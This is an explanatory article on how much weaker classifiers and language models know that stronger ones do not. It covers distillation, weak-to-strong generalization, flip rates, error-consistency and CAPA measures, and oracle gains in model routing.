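# What Weaker Models Know That Stronger Models Do Not, and How to Transfer It

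## Background on classifiers, distillation and weak supervision

Two machine-learning models trained for the same task make partly different mistakes, so the one with the lower overall score is usually right on some inputs that the better one gets wrong. Researchers call whatever makes this possible complementary knowledge. Knowledge transfer is the attempt to move that knowledge into the better model by training it further. If this worked reliably, the many small, old or cheap models already available could help improve larger ones. Knowledge transfer also bears on the AI safety question of how people could train systems that outperform them at the task they are teaching.

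*Simplifying Knowledge Transfer in Pretrained Models* (Jain, Karthik and Gandhi, 2025) compares two image classifiers of the same design, ViT-S and ViT-T, on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs with 50,000 images held out for checking. ViT-S gets 78.8% of those images right, and ViT-T, with about a quarter as many adjustable parameters, gets 75.5%. Both are right on 70.9%, so only the weaker model is right on the remaining 4.6%, or about 2,300 images. Training a stronger model to reproduce a weaker one's outputs, in the hope that it will learn to classify such images, usually makes the stronger model worse. In *Fantastic Gains and Where to Find Them* (Roth, Thede and colleagues, 2023), a different ImageNet classifier with 84.57% accuracy lost 1.57 points after copying one with 79.09%.

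### Classifiers and how they learn

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and picks one class from a fixed list. For ImageNet the list has 1,000 entries. A neural network does this by computing one real number per class, called a logit, where a higher logit means more support for that class. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

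$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The results are all positive and sum to one, and the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. That class is the model's prediction. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the prediction matches the correct label. It does not show which inputs those are. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that two models with 50% accuracy may fail on completely different examples.

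Language models work the same way. Their classes are tokens (words and word fragments from a fixed vocabulary), and the softmax gives the probability that each token comes next. Most of what follows about image classifiers therefore also applies to language models.

Training sets the network's parameters (ViT-S has about 22 million). The training program runs a batch of examples through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows as the outputs move away from their targets), and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When the targets are correct labels, the usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. For a photograph of a cat, the loss is 0.33 if the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.72, and 3.9 if it gives 0.02.

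Training often happens in two rounds. Pretraining is the long first round on a large, general dataset; a language model learns to predict the next token across a vast quantity of text. Fine-tuning starts from the resulting parameters and continues on a smaller dataset chosen for one task. Papers on image classifiers use "pretrained" for a model that has finished its training on ImageNet and can already classify images. A pretrained language model may have an ability that it does not yet show on a given task, while a pretrained ImageNet classifier already has a measured accuracy that further training could lower.

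### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output probabilities of another, the teacher. The teacher does not have to be the better model.

A teacher's probabilities give a student more information than a label does. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph labelled "cat" for which a teacher outputs 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. The student can learn from these probabilities that this particular cat is closer to a fox than to a dog.

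Often the teacher's top probability is so near to one that the rest are too small to affect training. The remedy is a temperature, a positive number $T$ that divides every logit before the softmax:

$$p_k^{(T)} = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

At $T=1$ this is the ordinary softmax. Raising $T$ flattens the distribution without changing the order of the classes. In the cat example, $T=2$ gives 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08, and $T=4$ gives 0.37, 0.27, 0.20 and 0.15.

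The training program also needs a measure of how far the student's distribution $q$ lies from the teacher's distribution $p$. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Suppose the student gives the cat photograph 0.60, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.05. The divergence is then about 0.17, and the largest contribution comes from "fox", where the student's probability is half the teacher's. Swapping the student and teacher in the formula gives 0.22. *Rethinking the Role of Temperature in Large Language Model Distillation* (Luong and Chen, 2026) calls the teacher-first version forward KL and the student-first version reverse KL. Forward KL weights each class by the teacher's probability, so the student has to cover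 every class that is plausible under the teacher's distribution. Reverse KL weights each class by the student's probability and tends to concentrate the student on the teacher's main answers.

Put together, with $y$ for the true label, the distillation loss on one example is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda \, T^2 \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(p_{\text{teacher}}^{(T)} \,\big\|\, p_{\text{student}}^{(T)}\right) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CE}\!\left(y, p_{\text{student}}\right)$$

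where CE is the cross-entropy with the true label, computed at temperature 1. The mixing weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the teacher drops out and this is ordinary training. At 1 the true labels drop out, and the student has only the teacher to go on.

The factor $T^2$ looks arbitrary but has a simple origin. For each student logit $z_i$, the slope of the KL term is

$$\frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}}{\partial z_i} = \frac{1}{T}\left(q_i^{(T)} - p_i^{(T)}\right)$$

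so training lowers a logit where the student's probability exceeds the teacher's and raises it where the student's falls short. At high temperatures the difference in the brackets itself shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, because both distributions flatten out, and the whole slope shrinks as $1/T^2$. Multiplying by $T^2$ cancels this, and $\lambda$ keeps roughly the same meaning when someone changes the temperature. In practice many researchers never touch it. Luong and Chen note that most work on distilling language models leaves $T$ at 1, and Jain and colleagues do the same for images.

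Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) introduced and named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted smaller models because a large network, or a collection of networks, could be accurate but too expensive to serve to millions of users. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that a small model could acquire much of what a large collection had learned by matching its logits. Hinton and colleagues showed that their method becomes equivalent to logit matching at very high temperatures, provided the logits for each example average to zero. In a first test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A small network made 146 when trained alone and 74 when also trained to match the large network's softened outputs.

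The teacher in that work was better than the student, and the student started from scratch. Copying the teacher could hardly do harm because the student had no skill to damage. Fang and colleagues describe how distillation has since spread well beyond compression, but Roth and colleagues observe that most research on it still assumes an untrained student.

### Forgetting, and keeping both models instead

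Forgetting happens when further training makes a model lose correct behaviour it already had. A network uses the same parameters for every image, so an update that moves the student towards the teacher on one image also shifts its outputs on others, including images it used to get right. According to Roth and colleagues, the students in their experiments got worse because they lost more old knowledge than they gained from the teacher.

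A weaker teacher adds a more direct problem, because the slope given above depends on the teacher's and student's probabilities but not on the true label. When ViT-S gets an image right and ViT-T gets it wrong, the distillation term pulls ViT-S towards the wrong class as strongly as it pulls towards the right class on other images. Whenever the teacher is less accurate, the images that only the student gets right must outnumber those that only the teacher gets right (here about 7.9% against 4.6%). A student that copied ViT-T perfectly would have ViT-T's accuracy of 75.5%. The true-label term pulls towards the right class on images where only ViT-S is right, and how much this helps depends on $\lambda$ and on the pair of models.

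An ensemble can improve accuracy without transferring knowledge between models. It keeps both models, runs every input through each, and averages their outputs. For example, if the stronger model gives a cat photograph 0.45 for cat and 0.55 for fox, and the weaker one gives 0.80 and 0.20, the average is 0.625 for cat, which corrects the stronger model's mistake. Neither model's parameters change, so neither forgets anything. Averaging can still produce a wrong answer when the weaker model gives a high probability to the wrong class. For ViT-S and ViT-T, Jain and colleagues found that averaging the softmax outputs gives 79.69% accuracy, a little under one percentage point more than ViT-S alone.

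An ensemble needs more computation at run time, because both models have to process every input for as long as the system is in use. Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, say that the smallest conventional ensemble, two models of equal size, doubles the computation for training and for use. They propose pairing a large model with a much smaller and less accurate one, which adds only about 10–20% more computation. Instead of taking a plain average, they multiply each model's logits by a weight tuned on held-out data, since with equal weights a poor partner can make the predictions worse than the large model's own. Because the added computation is modest, ensembling is a serious competitor to transfer, though transfer produces a single model that takes no more computation to run than before.

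### The weak-to-strong setup

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) also used weaker teachers in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, but to study a problem with human supervision. They were concerned that developers steer language models largely by having people rate the outputs, which works only while people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Nobody can reliably rate a million lines of intricate code, for example. To study this problem with existing models, they replaced the human with a small model.

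"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" splits a labelled dataset in half. The researchers fine-tune a small pretrained model on one half with the true labels. This model is the weak supervisor, and its test accuracy is the weak performance. The supervisor then labels the other half, and its mistakes are left in. The researchers fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on these weak labels alone, and its test accuracy is the weak-to-strong performance. For comparison, they also fine-tune the large model on true labels, which gives the strong ceiling performance. The student is not trained on true labels, but the researchers need them to train the supervisor and score the results.

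For the language tasks in the study, the weak labels are the supervisor's class probabilities. Training on them is distillation from a weaker teacher with $\lambda = 1$ and $T = 1$, the same method that harms ImageNet classifiers. But the students start differently. Roth and colleagues began with students that had already learned the task from true labels, whereas the large language model has only been pretrained, so it has no task-specific training to overwrite.

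Burns and colleagues argue that a student can outperform its supervisor because pretraining has already given the larger student model most of what it needs. The weak labels only have to indicate which task to perform. Bringing out an ability that a model already has, without adding new knowledge, is called elicitation. The counterargument is that the loss rewards exact imitation, so the student may learn the supervisor's errors along with the task. Burns and colleagues also concede that their setup may make elicitation artificially easy, because pretraining text contains plenty of human-level performance to learn from, and there may be no comparable record of superhuman performance.

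Their measure of success is performance gap recovered, or PGR, which *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out as

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the supervisor scores 70%, the student trained on its labels scores 76%, and the large model trained on true labels scores 82%. The student has closed 6 of the 12 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. A student that matched its supervisor would have a PGR of 0, one that reached the ceiling would have a PGR of 1, and one that fell below its supervisor would have a negative PGR. PGR is unstable when the gap is small. If the ceiling were 72%, a one-point change in the student's accuracy would change PGR by 0.5.

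PGR compares the student with its supervisor, while transfer gain, the usual measure in work on image classifiers, compares the student with itself before the transfer. PGR can therefore be positive when transfer gain is negative. If the large model in the example could already score 78% from a well-written prompt, then training on weak labels lowered its score to 76%. The transfer gain is −2 points, but the PGR is still 0.5.

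The ceiling is an estimate, although Burns and colleagues describe it as "everything the strong model knows" and Goel and colleagues call the model behind it the strong elicited model. A student can in principle beat it, which gives a PGR above 1. This could happen because fine-tuning on true labels failed to bring out all that the large model could do, or because the supervisor's labels were right in places where the large model was wrong even at its best.

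## Measuring what a weaker model knows that a stronger one does not

Measuring complementary knowledge requires having both models classify labelled examples that neither saw in training, then counting how often both are right, only one is right, or both are wrong. The models' accuracies alone don't determine these counts. If the accuracies are 80% and 75%, the share of examples that only one model gets right could be anywhere from 5% to 45%.

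### The two-by-two table

With ViT-S as the student and ViT-T as the teacher, Jain and colleagues counted the ImageNet images that both models get right (70.9%), that exactly one gets right (12.5%), and that both get wrong (16.6%). They made this count to analyse their own training method and did not split the 12.5% by model. Subtracting 70.9% from each model's accuracy gives the share that only that model gets right, which completes the table.

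| | ViT-T right | ViT-T wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ViT-S right** | 70.9% | 7.9% | 78.8% |
| **ViT-S wrong** | 4.6% | 16.6% | 21.2% |
| **Total** | 75.5% | 24.5% | 100% |

An image that the teacher gets right and the student gets wrong is a positive flip. An image that the student gets right and the teacher gets wrong is a negative flip. Write $r_+$ and $r_-$ for their shares of the test set, and $a$ for the share that both models get right. Then

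$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{student}} = a + r_-, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_{\text{teacher}} = a + r_+$$

and subtracting one from the other gives

$$r_- - r_+ = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{student}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{teacher}}$$

The accuracy gap fixes the difference between the two flip rates (here about 3.4 points) and leaves their size open. One more number settles the size. If $D$ is the share of examples on which exactly one model is right, then

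$$r_+ = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(D - (\mathrm{acc}_{\text{student}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{teacher}})\right)$$

which again gives (12.5 − 3.4)/2, or about 4.6%. This is handy for papers that publish accuracies and an overall figure for disagreement. The figure has to count differences in correctness, though. Many papers count differences in the predicted class instead, and that number is larger, because two models can both be wrong and still predict different classes.

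Roth and colleagues measure complementary knowledge with the positive flip rate. Mania and Sra (2020) call the same quantity the dominance probability in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* Among 66 ImageNet models, they found it was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of pairs, so 4.6% is ordinary.

The oracle accuracy is the share of images that at least one of the two models gets right, which equals the student's accuracy plus the positive flips. For this pair it is 83.4%. Reaching it would require picking the right model for every image without seeing the label. Averaging the two models' outputs gives 79.7%, which closes less than a fifth of the gap between ViT-S's own accuracy and the oracle accuracy.

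### Adjusting for accuracy

If the two models made their mistakes independently, ViT-T would be right on 75.5% of the images that ViT-S gets wrong, the same as its accuracy on all images. The positive flip rate would then be 0.755 × 0.212, or about 16%. The actual rate is 4.6%, less than a third of that. ViT-T is right on only about 22% of the images that ViT-S gets wrong, so most images that are hard for one model are hard for the other too.

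Error consistency turns this comparison into a single score. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced it in *Beyond accuracy* to compare image classifiers with human observers. It starts from the observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$, the share of examples on which both are right or both are wrong. Two accurate models agree often by chance alone, so the formula subtracts the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies:

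$$c_{\text{exp}} = \mathrm{acc}_1\,\mathrm{acc}_2 + (1-\mathrm{acc}_1)(1-\mathrm{acc}_2), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a score of 1 means that they are right and wrong on exactly the same examples. For ViT-S and ViT-T, observed agreement is 0.709 + 0.166 = 0.875 and expected agreement is 0.595 + 0.052 = 0.647. Error consistency is therefore 0.228/0.353, or about 0.65, which means the models differ in correctness on about 35% as many images as independent models would.

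*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) offers another interpretation of the score, in which one classifier copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a random share of the examples and produces its own result independently on the rest. If the two classifiers are equally accurate, error consistency equals the copied share. Otherwise, the formula includes a correction factor that depends on which classifier does the copying. It gives a copied share of about 68% if ViT-T copies ViT-S and about 62% if ViT-S copies ViT-T.

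Unequal accuracies also lower the maximum possible error consistency, which matters when one model is weaker by design. Suppose a student has 90% accuracy, a teacher has 60%, and the student is right on everything the teacher gets right, so there are no positive flips. Observed agreement is 0.70, expected agreement is 0.58, and error consistency is 0.29. This low score comes entirely from the student's higher accuracy and is not a sign of complementary knowledge. ViT-S and ViT-T have similar accuracies, so their maximum possible score is about 0.90.

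### CAPA

Error consistency counts two wrong answers as agreement even when they are different wrong answers. It also ignores probabilities, so a model that gives "cat" 51% counts the same as one that gives it 99%. Goel and colleagues designed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement, or CAPA, to fix both problems. It keeps the shape of the formula and redefines the two terms. For models 1 and 2 and a test set $D$, observed agreement becomes

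$$c^{p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{k} p_1(k \mid x)\, p_2(k \mid x)$$

This is the probability that the models would give the same answer if each drew its answer at random from its own output distribution. Expected agreement uses $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$, the average probability that each model gives the correct answer:

$$c^{p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + (1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{K_x - 1}$$

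where $K_x$ is the number of options for example $x$. The last factor assumes that independent models spread their remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. CAPA is then

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^{p}_{\text{obs}} - c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c^{p}_{\text{exp}}}$$

Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with options A and B. The correct answer is A on the first question and B on the second. One model gives A a probability of 0.9 on the first question and 0.8 on the second, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both models choose A each time, so both get the first question right and the second wrong, and error consistency is 1. CAPA uses the probabilities instead of the chosen answers. If each model's answer is sampled from its probabilities, both pick A on the first question with probability 0.63 and both pick B with probability 0.03, so they agree with probability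 0.66. On the second question, they agree with probability 0.48 + 0.08 = 0.56. The observed agreement is the average of the two, 0.61.

Each model gives the correct answer an average probability of 0.55, so expected agreement is about 0.51 and CAPA is 0.21.

Part of that drop comes from the models' uncertainty, not from any difference between them. The first model has a CAPA of only 0.49 with an exact copy of itself, because two random draws from the same uncertain distribution often differ. CAPA approaches 1 only when the models agree and are nearly certain. Anyone comparing CAPA scores across pairs should therefore check whether some models are more confident than others.

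How a measure treats wrong answers matters most when there are many classes. For ViT-S and ViT-T, each image has 999 wrong classes, and both models are wrong on 16.6% of images. When probabilities are missing, Goel and colleagues assign 1 to the predicted class and 0 to all others. With these values, the pair's CAPA would be 0.69 if the models gave the same wrong answer on every image they both got wrong, and 0.28 if they always gave different ones. With only two classes, each image has only one wrong answer, so this version of CAPA equals error consistency.

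Both scores stay the same when the two models are swapped. They measure how similar the models are but don't show which one is right where they differ. This makes them useful for comparing pairs with different accuracies, but the positive flip rate is still the measure of how much the student could gain from the teacher's correct answers.

### Choosing a baseline

A teacher that had learned nothing would still produce some positive flips. If it guesses at random among $K$ classes, it is right on one in $K$ of the student's errors, so its positive flip rate is $(1-\mathrm{acc}_{\text{student}})/K$. For ViT-S and 1,000 classes this is 0.02%. Roth and colleagues measured about 0.03% with randomised versions of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The rate from guessing is much higher with fewer classes. If a student has 80% accuracy on yes-or-no questions, random guessing produces positive flips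 on 10% of the questions.

On ImageNet, almost any trained network beats random guessing by a wide margin, including the stronger model retrained with a different random seed. The seed sets the initial parameters, the order of the examples and any random cropping of the images, so two runs with different seeds give networks with nearly the same accuracy but partly different mistakes. If the weaker model has no more positive flips than a second run of the stronger model, the count alone is no evidence that the weaker model has learned anything special.

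Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, with ten runs for each setting. Besides ImageNet they used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. They also recorded how often a second run changes a prediction that the first run got right (5.87% of the time on ImageNet). Multiplying that by accuracy gives the positive flip rate between two runs, which is the same in both directions:

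| Dataset and network | Accuracy | Predictions that differ between two runs | Positive flips between two runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-56 | 94.0% | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-56 | 73.3% | 26.8% | 8.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 76.0% | 15.2% | 4.5% |

The ImageNet figure is almost the same as the 4.6% for ViT-T and ViT-S. Error consistency separates the cases a little better, at about 0.76 for the two ResNet-50 runs and 0.65 for the ViT pair. So ViT-S and ViT-T differ somewhat more than two runs of one network do, but the comparison is imperfect because ResNet-50 has a different architecture and accuracy. The proper baseline would be a second ViT-S trained the same way as the first.

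Runs of the same network can make different predictions even when the seed is fixed. On CIFAR-10, Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained a smaller network several times with the same initial parameters and the same data in the same order. On GPUs, 3.7% of predictions still differed between runs, because GPU arithmetic is not exactly repeatable.

### Separating lasting differences from luck

Repeated training shows how much chance affects the result for each image. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) reports training the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times. The network classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of the runs. For that image, any two runs have a 23% chance (0.362 × 0.638) of producing a positive flip, even though they differ only in their seed.

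More generally, let $t_i$ be the share of the teacher's training runs that get example $i$ right, and $s_i$ the same share for the student. The expected positive flip rate between one run of each is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_+] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i\,(1 - s_i)$$

This can be well above zero even if the student is better on every example. With $t_i = 0.5$ and $s_i = 0.6$, one in five pairs of runs produces a positive flip. The teacher has a lasting advantage only on examples where $t_i > s_i$.

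Runs that score well by luck also do little better than average on new data. Jordan split the CIFAR-10 test set in half and picked the quarter of runs with the highest accuracy on one half. On the other half, those runs were only 0.02 percentage points better than average. Averaging several runs can still improve accuracy by evening out their random differences, but a second run of the stronger model could do this just as well as a weaker model could.

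Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) estimated how many flips remain after this correction in *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* They tested BERT, a family of language models, on tasks including judging whether one sentence follows from another. In single runs, BERT-Base was right and BERT-Large was wrong on 4.5% of all examples, and the reverse was true for 7%. But two BERT-Base models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed gave different predictions on about 8% of examples, even though their accuracies differed by just 0.1 points. Seed noise could therefore account for most of the 4.5%.

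To separate the two, Zhong and colleagues pretrained each size of model ten times and fine-tuned each result five times. They combined the five fine-tuned versions into one ensemble, which left ten independent predictors per size. Their method then has three steps:

1. For each example, compute the share of the smaller predictors that are right minus the share of the larger ones. Count the examples on which the smaller size leads by at least some threshold, such as 0.4.
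2. Shuffle the predictors into two mixed groups, each with five of the smaller size and five of the larger, and count again. The groups have the same make-up, so any lead is luck.
3. Subtract the second count from the first. The result is a lower bound on the share of examples where the smaller size is truly better, and the largest result over all thresholds gives the best bound.

When BERT-Mini, the smallest model, was compared with BERT-Large, 4.2% of examples passed a threshold of 0.4, but about 0.35% could be explained by luck. The smaller model was therefore truly better on at least 3.9% of examples. For BERT-Base against BERT-Large, the lower bound was 1.2%, about a quarter of the flips seen in a single comparison. The true share could be higher because the method is designed to undercount.

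A more familiar approach applies Fisher's exact test to each example to check whether the smaller size is right more often than chance would explain, then corrects for running thousands of tests. This approach found no such examples for BERT-Base against BERT-Large, even with ten predictors per size. The mixed-group method gave a bound above zero with only two per size, so it does not require training many models.

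### Sampling error and wrong labels

Repeating training with different seeds measures how much the score varies between training runs. The choice of test examples adds a separate error, which bootstrapping can estimate from a single pair of models. Bootstrapping randomly draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, allowing repeats and keeping the two models' results on each example together. It recomputes the score, repeats this many times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores. Klein and colleagues found that with 400 examples and a true error consistency of 0.5, this range is about 0.2 wide. ImageNet is large enough that this error is small. The 4.6% for ViT-T is accurate to within about 0.2 points, whereas with 400 images the margin would be about 2 points.

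A paired significance test checks only whether two models differ in accuracy. McNemar's test, the usual choice, uses only the examples on which exactly one model is right. ViT-S and ViT-T have about 6,250 of these. If the models were equally accurate, each would be the one that is right on about 3,125, give or take about 40. ViT-T is right on about 2,280, so ViT-S's lead is not due to chance in which images are in the test set. The test does not show whether those 2,280 images would still be positive flips after retraining.

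Wrong labels are harder to deal with because retraining doesn't remove them. If a photograph of a fox is labeled "cat", a weaker model that predicts "cat" is counted as right and a stronger model that predicts "fox" is counted as wrong. Zhong and colleagues checked the labels by hand for examples that BERT-Mini almost always got right and BERT-Large almost always got wrong, mixed with ordinary examples so that the annotator did not know which were which. In the sentence-pair task, the label was clearly correct for 66% of the examples that favored BERT-Mini and 86% of the ordinary ones. Wrong labels had inflated the number of examples that favored BERT-Mini, but it kept a real advantage on some after they adjusted for this. The sample was small, about 100 examples per task.

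### Looking for areas of expertise

The distribution of flips over classes also fits a teacher with areas of expertise better than one that makes lucky guesses. Roth and colleagues found that positive flips on ImageNet are concentrated in a few classes, especially when the teacher is weaker than the student. The classes with the most flips also tend to be related in meaning. Their similarity, measured with a separate model trained on images and text, was nearly double the average for ImageNet classes.

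Clustering of flips in certain classes could still be seed noise. Networks are least consistent between classes that look alike, such as similar breeds of dog, so the flips between two runs of the same model probably cluster too. ViT-T's 2,280 positive flips also average only about 2.3 for each of the 1,000 classes, and if they fell at random, around nine classes would have seven or more. A stricter check would find the classes with the most flips on one half of the images and test whether ViT-T keeps its advantage in them on the other half. Running the same check on two ViT-S models would show how much clustering to expect from the seed alone.

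## How often weaker models are right where stronger ones are wrong

ViT-S and ViT-T are a single pair of closely related models, so their 4.6% might not be typical. Roth and colleagues studied 466 random pairs of ImageNet classifiers from timm, a public library, covering 301 models. The models varied in size and accuracy, and were convolutional networks, transformers or MLPs. For each pair, the researchers compared the positive flip rate with the teacher's accuracy minus the student's.

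### The survey of ImageNet models

A teacher that beats its student by 10 points must produce positive flips on at least 10% of the images, because the two flip rates differ by exactly the accuracy gap. A teacher that is less accurate than its student could produce none, if the student also got right every image the teacher did. In the survey, the positive flip rate fell as teachers got worse, but it levelled off at around 2%, even for teachers up to 20 points less accurate than their students. That is about 1,000 of the 50,000 test images, and more than sixty times the rate for randomised networks.

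These images get harder to use as the accuracy gap widens. Suppose the student is right on 80% of images, the teacher is right on 60%, and positive flips make up 2%. Negative flips must then make up 22%, so copying the teacher would hurt on eleven images for every one on which it would help. For ViT-T and ViT-S, that ratio is less than two to one. The weak teacher is also right on only 10% of the student's errors, although it is right on 60% of all images.

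Roth and colleagues used entropy to measure how far the flips concentrate in a few of the 1,000 classes. If $q_c$ is the share of a teacher's positive flips that fall in class $c$, the entropy of the distribution is

$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{1000} q_c \log q_c$$

Entropy is zero when all the flips fall in one class and reaches its maximum of about 6.9 when every class has the same number of flips. Across the 466 pairs, it fell as the teacher got weaker relative to the student.

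Some of this trend would appear even if flips fell on classes at random, because a small number of flips would be spread less evenly over the 1,000 classes than a large number. In the example above, the weaker model has 1,000 flips and the stronger model has 11,000 in the other direction. If the flips were random, the entropy would be about 6.3 for the 1,000 and about 6.9 for the 11,000. Low entropy is therefore evidence of a weak teacher's specialisation only to the extent that it is below the entropy of the same number of random flips.

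This problem does not affect the finding that the classes with the most flips are related in meaning, because randomly scattered flips would not produce that pattern. Roth and colleagues ranked each pair's classes by number of flips, took the classes that held the first 2%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of all flips, and compared their meanings using CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Seed noise could still explain the pattern.

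Luck also affects the 2% figure, because the survey compared only one trained copy of each finished public model and so counted both lasting advantages and lucky runs as flips. Luck is unlikely to explain every flip, since in the BERT experiments BERT-Mini kept some advantage over the much larger BERT-Large after the correction for seed noise.

### Why "rare" and "always present" are both true

Mania and Sra wanted to explain why classifiers' accuracies on one test are often close to a linear function of their accuracies on another. Part of their explanation is that a weaker model is seldom right where a stronger one is wrong, which limits how much the models' ranking can change on a new test. Although the accuracies in their analysis ranged from 21% to 83%, the rate at which the weaker model was right and the stronger one wrong was below 9% for every pair.

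A maximum of 9% is compatible with a minimum near 2%. The two papers seem to disagree because they compare the rate with different baselines. If models with accuracies of 80% and 60% made mistakes independently, the weaker model would be right and the stronger one wrong on 12% of examples. The actual rate of about 2% is low by comparison, but it is high compared with what guessing among 1,000 classes would produce.

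It also matters whether flips are counted as a share of all images or of the student's errors. For a student with 90% accuracy, positive flips on 2% of images make up a fifth of its errors. Mania and Sra could reasonably neglect 2% when explaining a trend across dozens of models, but even a fraction of that would be a useful gain for someone trying to improve an ImageNet classifier that already scores 85%.

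The amount also depends on how differently the two models learned. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) argue in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* that models trained by different methods learn some of the same features, but each also learns some that the other does not. They tested this with embeddings, the lists of numbers that networks compute for an image before choosing a class. A simple classifier that used both models' embeddings did better than one that used either model's alone. The gain was larger for models that differed in training data than for models that differed only in random starting parameters. The best combination joined ResNet-50 with a version of CLIP, which learns from images and their captions instead of class labels.

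This evidence concerns what the networks compute internally, and making use of those computations required training a new classifier on correct labels. It still suggests that the survey of ImageNet models is a fairly hard case, because those models all learned the task from the same dataset. A weaker model trained on data from a different source may have more to offer than its accuracy suggests.

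### Regressions when a model is updated

When a company replaces an old classifier with a better one, average accuracy goes up, but the new model misclassifies some photographs that the old one got right, and users notice. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan et al., 2020) aims to reduce these regressions. The literature on updates calls them negative flips because it looks at the change from old to new. The same cases are called positive flips when the old model is the teacher and the new one is the student.

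Yan and colleagues add a term to the new model's training loss that pulls it towards the old model, with extra weight on examples that the old model gets right. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a version that uses the squared distance between the two models' logits. For example $i$, with $f$ for a model's logits, the loss has the form

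$$\mathcal{L}_i = \mathrm{CE}(y_i, f^{\text{new}}) + \left(\alpha + \beta\,\mathbb{1}[\text{old model right on } x_i]\right)\left\| f^{\text{new}}(x_i) - f^{\text{old}}(x_i) \right\|^2$$

The bracket $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ applies to every example, and $\beta$ applies only where the old model is right. When $\alpha$ is zero, the new model is not trained to copy the old model's mistakes.

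The method reduces regressions, but that alone does not make the new model more accurate. Yan and colleagues describe the aim as favouring, among models with the same error rate, the one that best preserves the old model's correct answers. Suppose ViT-S replaced ViT-T and its accuracy stayed at 78.8%. Cutting regressions from 4.6% to 3.6% would then also cut the images that only ViT-S gets right from 7.9% to 6.9%. ViT-S would gain some of ViT-T's correct answers but lose an equal number of its own. A transfer gain requires the student's accuracy to rise, so a drop in regressions is not enough to show one.

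### Pools of language models

Most of the recent figures for language models come from research on routers, programs that send each question to one of several models. The highest accuracy a router can reach is called the oracle accuracy of its pool of models. The oracle gain is the oracle accuracy minus the accuracy of the best single model in the pool.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often weaker models are right where stronger ones are wrong, using 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models took two tests. The first was a mix of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions, most of which they answer correctly, and the second was MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 small models of about 7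 to 9 billion parameters on 15 datasets, and 13 large flagship models from 2025 on 10 datasets. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 routing methods, which choose a model for each question, on five collections of questions with pools of 9 to 112 models.

| Pool | Models | Best single model | Oracle accuracy | Oracle gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen, easier mix | 15 | 92.3% | 96.7% | 4.4 |
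| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 15 | 85.0% | 97.0% | 12.0 |
| Li and colleagues, small models | 20 | 68.0% | 91.6% | 23.6 |
| Li and colleagues, flagship models | 13 | 66.0% | 85.7% | 19.7 |
| Lu and colleagues, five collections | 9–112 | varies | varies | 11.4–37.2 |

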